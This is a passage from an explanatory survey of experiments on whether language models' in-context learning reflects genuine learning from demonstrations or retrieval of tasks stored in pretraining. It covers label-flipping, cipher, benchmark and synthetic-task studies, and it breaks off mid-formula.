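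Slow re-weighting, without any shifting, could also explain the addition test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model already stores "add, then add one" as a rare task, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 against ordinary addition. Because people make mistakes, it also assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to an ordinary sum being too high by exactly one. Each altered demonstration then multiplies the odds of the rare task by 100, so they are 1 to 100 after one demonstration, even after two, and 10,000 to 1 after four. The model would answer with ordinary sums first and altered sums later, much as GPT-4 did, without any centre moving.

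In the worked case, shifting shows up as a prediction that moves from 1 to 0.4 through intermediate values. GPT-4 couldn't have shown this gradual change because there are no whole numbers between *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + 1. The experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can override a strong prior, but weaker evidence that the model constructed a mapping it didn't have.

### Ideal predictors and real ones

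Lin and Lee list two limitations of their analysis. Real pretraining tasks are complex, often categorical and rarely linear, and the analysis assumes noise-free demonstrations in the prompt. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training data perfectly, and it isn't clear that language models come close to this.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested this with a similar prior. A prompt often describes a task as well as demonstrating it, but the description may be out of date or meant for a different task. The paper's prior therefore mixes two groups of tasks, a narrow one around the described task and a wide one for everything else. The paper measures a description's value by the number of demonstrations it can replace. For an ideal predictor estimating five coefficients, a very precise description that is certain to be relevant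 replaces about 106 demonstrations. If one description in ten is about the wrong task, the same description replaces only 4.7. Its value rises to 83.5 demonstrations when the prompt also contains a hundred demonstrations, because they help the predictor judge whether the description applies.

Transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on such problems came close to the ideal predictor. In the setting with the largest shortfall, a description helped the network as much as 14.3 demonstrations would, and the ideal predictor as much as 16.1. The networks also still applied their training prior at test time. Those trained with one irrelevant description in ten discounted descriptions even when every test description was relevant, and got only 60% of the possible benefit.

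Pretrained language models did worse. Nguyen and colleagues stated in the prompt how precise and reliable each description was. Without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), every model they tested still made far too little use of very precise descriptions. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal. This suggests that a language model's direct answer only roughly matches the Bayesian update, even when the prompt supplies the prior.

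There is also more direct evidence against the Bayesian account. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on getting statistical priors from language models, cites work from the same year which found that language models violate the martingale property. A learner has this property if its future prediction, averaged over the data it expects to see next, equals its present one. Bayesian learners have it whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. If language models lack it, Lin and Lee's formulas can still predict the general shape of their errors, but they don't describe how the models make their predictions.

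Even for a perfect Bayesian, the split between learning and retrieval depends on how the prior is divided into groups. The prior covers every linear function, so the one with coefficient 0.4 had nonzero density from the start. It was three standard deviations from the centre of the +1 group, where the density is about 1% of that at the centre. The demonstrations raised the probability of functions near 0.4 and lowered that of functions near 1, which moved the centre. Shifting a group therefore also means re-weighting the individual functions in it. If the +1 group were divided into a thousand narrow groups, nearly all of the learning would count as retrieval, but every prediction would stay the same.

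Lin and Lee's distinction still captures a difference between what the model stores and what the demonstrations supply. The model needs to store only the centres, weights and widths of its groups, and the demonstrations supply a particular value of *w* and nothing else. If the outputs in the prompt follow the square of the input, the ideal predictor will keep fitting straight lines to them, however many demonstrations it gets.

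## New pairings of inputs and outputs

GPT-4's answers to the altered addition problems could have come from a rare task it had already stored. To rule out this kind of explanation, an experimenter can pair inputs with outputs in a way that cannot have appeared in the pretraining data. If the model then applies the pairing to an input that isn't in the prompt, it must have learned the pairing from the demonstrations. Most experiments of this kind change only the labels on ordinary sentences from standard datasets, so they are easy to run on almost any model.

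Conversely, if a model does just as well when the demonstrations have the wrong labels, it can't be getting the task from how they pair inputs with labels.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues provided the original evidence of this second kind. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two ways of computing an answer with each, and counted these as 12 models in their main result. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations from one of 26 datasets of classification or multiple-choice questions. Giving the demonstrations random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

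Labels that were always wrong often did little harm too. In classification, MetaICL, a model fine-tuned to use demonstrations, kept 92% of its gain from them. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice, though it lost nearly ten points in classification.

Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations seem to have shown the models what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from, while pretraining supplied the link between the two. Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn new tasks in the strict sense of capturing how inputs correspond to labels, but accept that they learn in a broader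 sense that includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format.

This is good evidence that models don't need the pairing when they already know the task, but much weaker evidence that they can't use one. Random labels offer no consistent rule to learn, so even a model that could learn a new pairing might rely on its existing ability to recognise praise.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels do affect models, but that much of the effect doesn't show up in accuracy. If a model's probability for the correct label drops from 95% to 60%, its accuracy doesn't change because its answer is still right. So they also measured log-likelihood, the logarithm of the model's probability for the correct label. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number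 of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. If a model did better than chance with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse. For Llama 2 70B on film reviews, the average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct label by about 0.6.

Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier experiment found so little harm. Min and colleagues did not look at probabilities, and they mostly used 16 demonstrations, while the harm grows with more. Only one of their models had over 20 billion parameters, and larger models are affected more strongly. On some tasks the models may also have been close to chance from the start, so their performance had little room to fall.

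### Abstract labels

Pan and colleagues tried to measure recognition and learning separately. They say that a model only recognises the task if its prediction for a new input *x* satisfies

p(*y* | *x*, demonstrations as pairs) = p(*y* | *x*, list of inputs, list of labels)

A model can recognize a task even if it knows only which inputs and labels appeared, not which went together. For example, a list of film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, which the model can then perform using what it learned in training. Task learning, on this account, is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

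Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of demonstration. "Gold" demonstrations had the correct labels. "Random" ones had labels drawn at random from the usual set, so the models could rely only on recognizing the task. "Abstract" ones had numbers, letters or symbols as labels, paired correctly with the classes, and no wording that hinted at the task. Because the models associated "0" with negative sentiment, the researchers drew a new assignment of labels to classes for every prompt. They used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. They tested models from the GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) families.

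With random labels and eight demonstrations, even the smallest models scored above chance, GPT-3 by about ten points and OPT by about five. But accuracy stayed largely flat as the models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose to 32. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with gold labels. LLaMA 65B did not match its gold-label accuracy but also kept improving. With more than 16 demonstrations, the largest models were more accurate when abstract labels were assigned consistently than when meaningful labels were assigned at random.

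This pattern is hard to explain if demonstrations only tell the model which task to apply, because the list of abstract labels contains no hint of the task. However, accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for classifying sentiment, and the OPT results varied a lot between prompts. The gold and abstract prompts differed in wording as well as labels, so the gap in accuracy between them doesn't measure the effect of new labels alone.

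Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that size had a similar effect in other model families when the labels were "foo" and "bar". On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored at chance, while the 540-billion version scored well above it. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) applies the distinction between recognition and learning to models that take sound as input, and concludes that most earlier successes with audio demonstrations are consistent with recognition.

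Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, repeated the three conditions on copies of open models saved at different stages of pretraining. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions from one copy to the next, in some models more than half the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as competition between recognition and learning. They ignored changes of a percentage point or less, but the evidence for competition is still modest, because two unrelated scores with larger fluctuations would also move in opposite directions about half the time.

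### Picking up the answer words

A model that starts answering with "@" and "#" may have learned only that those are the permitted answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the labels in the demonstrations can limit a model's answers, using six models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to say whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", none of the models preferred "dog" for more than 12% of the dog descriptions. With balanced labels, the models preferred "dog" for 51% to 86% of them.

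Liu then gave the eight demonstrations a mixture of five nonsense labels: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models placed between 42% and 67% of their probability on these five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog". No rule connected the descriptions to the labels, so the models had adopted the labels without a pairing of inputs and outputs. Liu calls this retrieval from the set of labels in the prompt and argues that it contradicts the Bayesian account, under which varied nonsense should be uninformative. But nonsense labels are informative about what kind of word comes next, so a Bayesian learner that has seen eight of them in a row would have good reason to expect a ninth.

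A model that had picked up only which labels the prompt uses would choose between "@" and "#" at random and get about half the answers right. Accuracy with abstract labels is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds what the model would get by guessing among the labels in the prompt, as it did for the larger models in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

Kossen and colleagues used new categories as well as new labels. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. The messages cannot have been in the pretraining data, and no model could know how these two people write. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the larger Llama 2 models did best. Unlike in sentiment analysis with "@" and "#", the model also has to work out what distinguishes the two categories, here the two people's messages.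 Success could still come partly from copying, if each writer tended to return to the same subjects and the model reused the label of a similar message.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels make the prompt conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. The demonstrations consistently label praise "negative" and complaints "positive". A model that relies on its pretraining will still label new reviews correctly, while one that follows the prompt will have an accuracy well below 50% against the true labels.

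Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested models on several tasks with 16 demonstrations per class. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have scored 9.7%, so the model switched most of its answers but not all. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and small models in general barely changed their answers.

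When the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the same model after fine-tuning to follow instructions, never fell clearly below chance. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, however, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. The fine-tuning seems to have made the models better at adopting arbitrary pairings but worse at adopting ones that contradict their prior knowledge. A failure to follow flipped labels may therefore reflect a strong prior more than a weak ability to learn.

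Kossen and colleagues found that models could follow flipped labels more often than chance, but with much less confidence than correct ones. This gap in confidence levelled off before the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once there were enough demonstrations. Models learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones, regardless of which letter stood for which class. Kossen and colleagues concluded that preferences from pretraining have a lasting effect that demonstrations cannot overcome.

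An ideal learner with any doubt about its prior should grow more confident in the new pairing with every flipped demonstration, so a permanent plateau would show that these models are not ideal learners. It wouldn't show that they learn nothing, since they did follow the new pairing. The plateau may not be permanent. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used far more demonstrations and report that many-shot prompts can override pretraining biases that few-example prompts cannot.

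More recent repetitions have mostly used small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot override the meanings of labels. His main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, defined as the share of predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

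His other figures are more useful. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct demonstrations. After eight with flipped labels, 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels. A single flipped demonstration had lowered its accuracy on sentiment by only 5 to 10 points, so its answers were changing quickly when the experiment stopped. Every prompt also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations. On news articles with four possible topics, only 20.8% of answers followed the altered labels. These results suggest that eight demonstrations are too few for such models to switch completely, but not that the models are unable to switch.

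In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. They did very badly with demonstrations alone and much better with fine-tuning. This fits the older results, but much stronger models now exist and may switch to the new pairing more easily.

Flipping can also reveal a previously unknown prior. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to tell whether their activations had been altered by dropout, which sets some of them to zero, or by random noise. After one demonstration, Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the two alterations had their real names than when the names were swapped. Gemma4-31B showed the same pattern more weakly, possibly because its prior was too weak to show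 up without demonstrations. If so, an experimenter can't confirm that a pairing is new just by checking that the model fails at it without examples.

### Reversible and irreversible ciphers

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) object that abstract labels leave the inputs readable, so a model can still recognise the task, apply the classifier it already has and then map its answers to the symbols. They therefore scramble the inputs and keep the labels unchanged.

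Their method replaces some tokens in the text with other tokens. The reversible version gives each of these tokens a fixed replacement that no other token shares, so "love" might become "today" wherever it occurs. A reader with enough examples could work out the code. The irreversible version replaces the same tokens but picks a new random substitute for each occurrence, so there is no code to find. To keep the comparison fair, the method draws replacements from the same frequency band as the originals, because models handle common words better than rare ones.

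The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures learning. Both leave the same words readable, so recognising the task from those words should raise both scores. Only the reversible version contains a pattern the model could learn from the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, at judging whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative when 60% of the vocabulary is scrambled.

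| Demonstrations | Reversible | Irreversible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 72.3 | 64.7 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 82.6 | 72.5 | 10.1 |

The irreversible column supports the objection to abstract labels. Even with no code to break, the model reached 64.7% with 20 demonstrations from the readable words alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 7.6 points higher with the reversible cipher, and the difference grew as the prompt got longer, as one would expect from learning.

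Some of the clearest results came from Amazon reviews, one of the two sentiment datasets. With 20 demonstrations, all four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better on the reversible cipher for both datasets, by 3.0 to 7.6 points. On a sentence-completion test, the difference ranged from slightly below zero for Gemma 2 to 9.5 points for Qwen 2.5. On a test of what pronouns refer to, where only 10% of the vocabulary was scrambled, the difference never exceeded 1.8 points. Fang and colleagues point out that small differences don't necessarily mean models are poor learners, because deciphering makes every task harder.

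Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B model on both ciphers, but the difference between its two scores was no larger. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that learning improves with model size. Their comparison covered a much wider range of sizes, though, and Llama 3.1 8B is far more capable than the small models in their study. The larger Llama may also be better at using the readable words, which would raise both scores without changing the difference.

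It is less clear what the models learned. A model might work out that "today" stands for "love", or it might learn only that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews. Both would be task learning, since neither fact was in the weights. But the model might also copy the label of an earlier review that contains "today". Fang and colleagues chose demonstrations that shared scrambled words with the test review wherever they could. Those words still match after scrambling under the reversible cipher, but usually not under the irreversible one, so copying could account for part of the difference.

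Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of deciphering inside Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced 30 common words and, at each replacement, compared how highly the model's middle and later layers ranked the original word and its replacement as the next token. As the examples accumulated, the replacement came to rank above the original under the reversible cipher, but there was no trend under the irreversible one. However, repeating a word in a prompt makes the model more likely to predict it anyway, and only the reversible cipher uses the same replacement each time. The result is therefore consistent with deciphering, but also with an effect of repetition alone.

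### Relabelling as a stored skill

Scrambled inputs reduce the help a model gets from recognising the task. But the model may still be using a skill it acquired in training, such as attaching new names to familiar categories or reading text with words replaced. Web text contains plenty of practice at this, because people define abbreviations, invent code words and label the groups in tables.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, showed that training can instil such a skill. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets whose labels they had replaced with arbitrary symbols, then tested them on 11 other datasets with symbols not used in tuning. When the prompt included instructions but used arbitrary labels, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 42.4%, exactly chance, to 58.2%, and that of a model with 62 billion parameters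 rose from 57.0% to 71.4%. The models also became 26.5 to 34.0 points better at following flipped labels, even though the tuning data contained none, but on average this only brought them back to around chance.

The tuned weights couldn't contain the particular pairings in the tests, so the models improved by getting better at using whatever pairing the prompt supplied. This ability seems to have been fairly general, because the smallest model, which was tuned on classification tasks, also improved by 18.2 points on quite different puzzles about lists of numbers, such as removing the last element.

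MetaICL was also fine-tuned on demonstrations, but with ordinary labels, and Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. They suggest that this training encouraged the model to ignore the pairing of inputs and labels and rely on easier clues. How much a model uses the pairing therefore depends heavily on whether its training made the pairing necessary, and a poor result may reflect that training more than an inability to learn new pairings.

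Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe what such a skill might consist of. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found that attention heads match the class of a new sentence to the classes in the demonstrations and copy the corresponding label. They call this learning because the model could not have memorised an arbitrary mapping. Someone who favours retrieval could accept this whole mechanism and reply that the model already had the classes and the matching procedure, and took the label from the prompt.

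Pan and colleagues allow for this reply when they concede that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. But using a stored procedure can't be enough to disqualify something as learning. The network that Akyürek and colleagues trained on linear functions also stored its fitting procedure, and so does any program that fits a line to data. The language model's weights didn't contain the fact that "@" meant praise in that particular prompt, so the model did learn something, but not much. Even with six classes, there are only 720 ways to assign six symbols to them, so the whole assignment amounts to fewer than ten yes-or-no facts.

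### Pairings that select a stored task

Pan and colleagues' definition has a further difficulty, because it treats any use of the pairing as learning, and a model can also use a pairing to choose between tasks it already knows. Suppose a prompt lists English words with their translations, and the model has to work out whether the user wants French or Spanish. It can usually tell from the translations alone, so this would still count as recognition. But suppose the inputs are "hot", "cold", "up" and "down", and the outputs are the same four words. The task is to give opposites if each word is paired with its opposite, and to repeat the word if each is paired with itself. Both prompts contain the same inputs and outputs, so the model can distinguish the tasks only by the pairing.

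A model that sees the first prompt and answers "wet" with "dry" has used the pairing, so by Pan and colleagues' definition it has learned the task, even though it had already learned about opposites in training. Similarly, in Lin and Lee's analysis, the pairing helps re-weight the stored groups as well as shift them. Following flipped labels may also be retrieval, since "say the opposite of the right answer" could itself be a stored task.

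The definition can also count answers as recognition when the model has not retrieved a stored mapping. When the models in Liu's experiment answered with nonsense words, they had no consistent pairing to use. If their answers depended only on which labels were in the prompt, they would meet the definition of recognition without drawing on any stored way of classifying animals. Accuracy with random labels measures how well a model does without a reliable pairing, and accuracy with abstract labels measures how well it does without familiar names. Neither directly measures whether the weights already encoded the mapping.

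Wang and colleagues use the same three kinds of label but define the terms more strictly, so that recognition uses only knowledge from pretraining and learning means solving the task solely from the demonstrations. None of these experiments shows learning in that sense, because a model needs to know English to get anything from a film review, and even a scrambled review leaves some words intact. Fang and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate learning from retrieval perfectly, since all learning involves some retrieval. They avoid the problem by comparing two ciphers to estimate how much a learnable pattern adds to what the model already knows.

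## Whole tasks built to be absent from pretraining

Abstract labels and ciphers disguise tasks that a model may have learned in pretraining, such as telling praise from complaint. An experimenter can instead invent the whole task, for example by writing the laws of a fictional country and asking the model to decide cases under them. To check that the task is new, the experimenter asks the same questions without the context. If the model still answers well, either it learned the task in pretraining or the answers are guessable.

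This control is necessary but easy to pass. A model asked for a phone number that appears only in its prompt will fail without the prompt and succeed with it, but few people would say it had learned a task. A good test therefore also needs a way to tell how the model used the context, and in particular whether it only copied from it.

### Invented laws and manuals

The tasks in *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) depend on material chosen to be absent from pretraining, such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules. Experts prepared each of its 500 contexts in one of three ways. Some contexts are invented, such as a programming language with its own syntax. Others alter real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, so that a model relying on its training would answer incorrectly. The rest use recent or obscure material, such as manuals for new products.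 Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work.

One invented context is the software documentation of a drone delivery company. The user wants to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and demands a command for skipping the safety checks, but the documentation contains no such command. To answer correctly, a model must refuse and write a legal alternative that includes a mandatory request for airspace. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but it left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and got no credit, because a model has to meet every criterion to solve a task.

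When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them, compared with 23.7% on the full benchmark with contexts included. It could therefore fully solve almost none of the tasks from what it already knew.

The strict scoring exaggerates the difference, though. A task has 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, which is unrealistic, a model that met 92% of them would solve about 25% of the tasks, while one that met 75% would solve less than 1%. So GPT-5.1 may have met most of the criteria even without the context. One criterion requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, which a model could have learned from the web. Comparing the share of criteria met with and without the context would better measure how much the context contributed.

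Strict scoring can also hide successful learning. In one task, GPT-5.2 used a table of measurements to correctly work out the angle at which an electron had entered a magnetic field. It failed because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position variables. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 35.3% included a formatting error, although most also involved ignoring or misusing something in the context.

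Five months after the benchmark came out, the best scores had barely changed. In July 2026, Tencent reported scores of 24.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for its own Hy3, according to *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology column 字母榜.

Models can solve more tasks that depend on a context if they first test themselves on it and make notes. In *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), copies of a model wrote questions about a context, answered them and marked the answers. Other copies used the failures to write notes on the context's rules and procedures. With these notes in the prompt, GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench rose from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%. The weights stayed the same and the notes came from the context alone, so on some of the tasks they had failed, the models already had the necessary information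 but hadn't put it in a form they could use.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

A score on new tasks doesn't show how much a model's earlier training helped. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of benchmarks, made this central to his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge (its priors), its experience and how far it has to generalise. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. In simplified form, the credit for reaching a given level of skill at a task is proportional to

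generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Mitchell's definition of learning requires only that performance improve with experience. Chollet's also accounts for what the system started with, so a model that picks up a game in two rounds gets little credit if it has practised a million similar games. This is close to the question of retrieval, but Chollet's formula is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows how to measure what its weights contribute to a given task.

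The ARC benchmarks are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that need only very basic concepts, such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by experiment, and they are scored on how many actions they take compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%.

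*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard test setup by November. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 100% can't be compared directly with Claude's 79%, because the adapted setup may have raised the score.

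The games come with no worked solutions or rulebook, so high scores are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can work out an unfamiliar game from its own trials. They don't show that models got better at learning between March and November, because the newer models have different weights and their developers may have trained them on similar games. In Chollet's terms, that training would count as experience and reduce the credit for each success.

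### A network trained only on synthetic tables

TabPFN's prior knowledge is much easier to identify. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe TabPFN, a transformer that fills in missing values in tables of data, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on more than 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones. To make each table, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, passed random numbers through it and recorded some of the results as columns, one of which became the target. The transformer was given the target's value in some rows and had to predict it in the others.

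After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table in which some rows have a known outcome, such as patients with a diagnosis, and others don't. The network compares values across each row and down each column, and predicts all the missing outcomes in a single forward pass. It doesn't read the column names, so it can't use medical knowledge. Only the diagnosed patients in the context show which measurements go with which diagnosis, so the network can't do the task without them.

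Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with standard methods on 29 real classification datasets, with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the results on each dataset so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939, and CatBoost, the strongest of the other methods, averaged 0.752. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds and did better than a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours.

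TabPFN is among the clearest demonstrations that a frozen network can fit a pattern it wasn't trained on, because no real data went into its training. But the program that generated its synthetic tables also defined a very broad prior, and TabPFN works well to the extent that real tables resemble ones the program could have produced. A particular mapping can be new to the network and still be within that prior's support, as with the linear functions that Akyürek and colleagues used. The result also doesn't show how a language model uses its prompt, since TabPFN could reduce its training error only by learning from the rows it was given.

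### Copying a similar example or combining several

A model might solve an invented task by finding a similar case in the prompt and reusing its answer. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because the most similar case usually has the right answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which copying gives the wrong answer.

Each prompt defines endings for four words. In one prompt, "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up nouns, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to supply the fourth, "big many wug". A model that copies the closest example will answer "wug-or-um", while one that combines the definitions will answer "wug-or-nak", even though the prompt never shows -or and -nak together. The words and endings change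 from prompt to prompt, so memorising them doesn't help.

Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to these two answers. Six models put at least 70% of the combined probability on the copied answer, eight put at most 30% on it, and three were in between. Size alone didn't explain the difference. Pythia, an older model with 12 billion parameters, copied, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion combined.

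They also blocked the models' attention to particular parts of the prompt at the point where the answer begins, and found that the two groups relied on different parts. For the Pythia models that copied, blocking the -um in the closest example had about twice as much effect as blocking the word "many" in the question. For the models that combined, blocking "many" had several times as much effect as blocking the example.

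The models that copied still used the question. In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of the requested word, such as "many", with the representation from a prompt that asked for the other word, such as "one". Every model changed its answer to match if the combination now requested was already in the prompt. If it wasn't, the Pythia models rarely produced it, while the others often did.

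Saved copies of OLMo-2-7B show how this ability develops over pretraining. The word in the question began to matter more than the closest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model couldn't write the right form without options until about 3.6 trillion. It could recall each ending and reproduce the combinations in the prompt long before then, but that wasn't enough for it to combine the parts correctly itself.

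A model that combines the endings has to choose each one according to the question and join them in a form it hasn't seen. This could be called copying in smaller pieces, since both endings are in the prompt and the three examples show the order in which to add them. But reusing the output of a similar demonstration would give a different answer.

Adding more demonstrations to a very long prompt could help because it gives the model more examples to copy from. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that on classification tasks with many labels, accuracy kept rising with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. They then split the demonstrations into blocks, so that each demonstration could draw only on others in its block, while the test input could draw on all of them. Performance stayed close to its original level. They concluded that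 the benefit comes mostly from having more relevant examples to look up, rather than from processing the whole set together.

This makes copying a plausible explanation for many of the gains in classification, but it doesn't rule out learning, because the model could still combine evidence from different blocks when it processes the test input. The answer also depends on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) distinguishes tasks where a few similar demonstrations are enough from tasks that require the model to understand all of them. The best models did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000.

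### New content and old procedures

Even a model that combines information from its prompt may be using a familiar procedure. Dou and colleagues say that in their benchmark the knowledge is new, but the model brings its own ability to reason with it. Physics textbooks explain how a charged particle moves in a magnetic field, so in the electron problem GPT-5.2 only had to fit a known law to new measurements. A fictional legal code contains new rules, but ordinary legal writing is full of examples of applying a rule to a case.

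Some of the contexts also contain new procedures, such as a workflow for organising a conference. To carry out a written workflow, though, a model relies on its existing ability to follow instructions. Tasks where the model has to discover a pattern for itself come closer to testing whether it can learn a procedure. The ten models in the original evaluation solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks based on experimental data, observations or simulations, about six percentage points below their average on the other categories. But some of these tasks, such as the electron problem, also need only a known method.

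As with arbitrary labels, relying on an old procedure doesn't rule out learning. A lawyer who studies a foreign legal code already knows how to read statutes, but we would still say the lawyer learned the code. It is more useful to ask which parts of a solution came from the prompt and which came from training.

Yang and colleagues gave small models further training, which provides some evidence on this. Training on ordinary passages that define a term and later use it didn't teach SmolLM2-1.7B to combine endings, even after a billion more tokens. In a smaller version of the model, they penalised ten attention heads for attending to the closest example, and those heads almost entirely stopped doing so. The model still couldn't produce the right form, so copying had not been masking an ability to combine endings.

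Training on synthetic documents with definitions of endings followed by questions about them did work. Like the fine-tuning on arbitrary symbols, this training taught the models a procedure, and the prompt supplied the definitions to combine. This is task learning as defined here, but it depended on that training.

The procedure was also quite specific. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned other copies on exercises, made from real documents, that required applying definitions. These copies became better at using labels that the prompt had redefined, but not at combining endings.

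## Dependence on the tasks seen in pretraining

A model that solves a task absent from its pretraining data may still rely on the tasks it saw there. If it works by retrieval, its predictions for a new task should be biased towards those pretraining tasks, because it can only draw on them. If it learns from the demonstrations, the choice of pretraining tasks should have little effect on its predictions. An experimenter who knows every pretraining task can calculate how a perfect retriever would answer a prompt and compare that with the model's answer.

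Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this for linear functions of eight variables. They drew *M* lists of eight coefficients from a normal distribution, each defining a task, and pretrained a transformer on only these *M* tasks. Each training sequence used one task and contained up to 16 inputs with their outputs. Each output was a weighted sum of the input's eight variables plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence, but the tasks repeated. After training, they tested the network on the same *M* tasks and on new ones from the same normal distribution.

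Only *M* tasks have nonzero probability in the pretraining data, so these new tasks are outside its support, unlike the test tasks of Akyürek and colleagues.

### Two reference predictors

The perfect retriever applies Bayes' rule to the *M* stored tasks. If *w*ᵢ is the coefficient list of task *i*, σ² is the noise variance and the sum runs over the demonstrations, then

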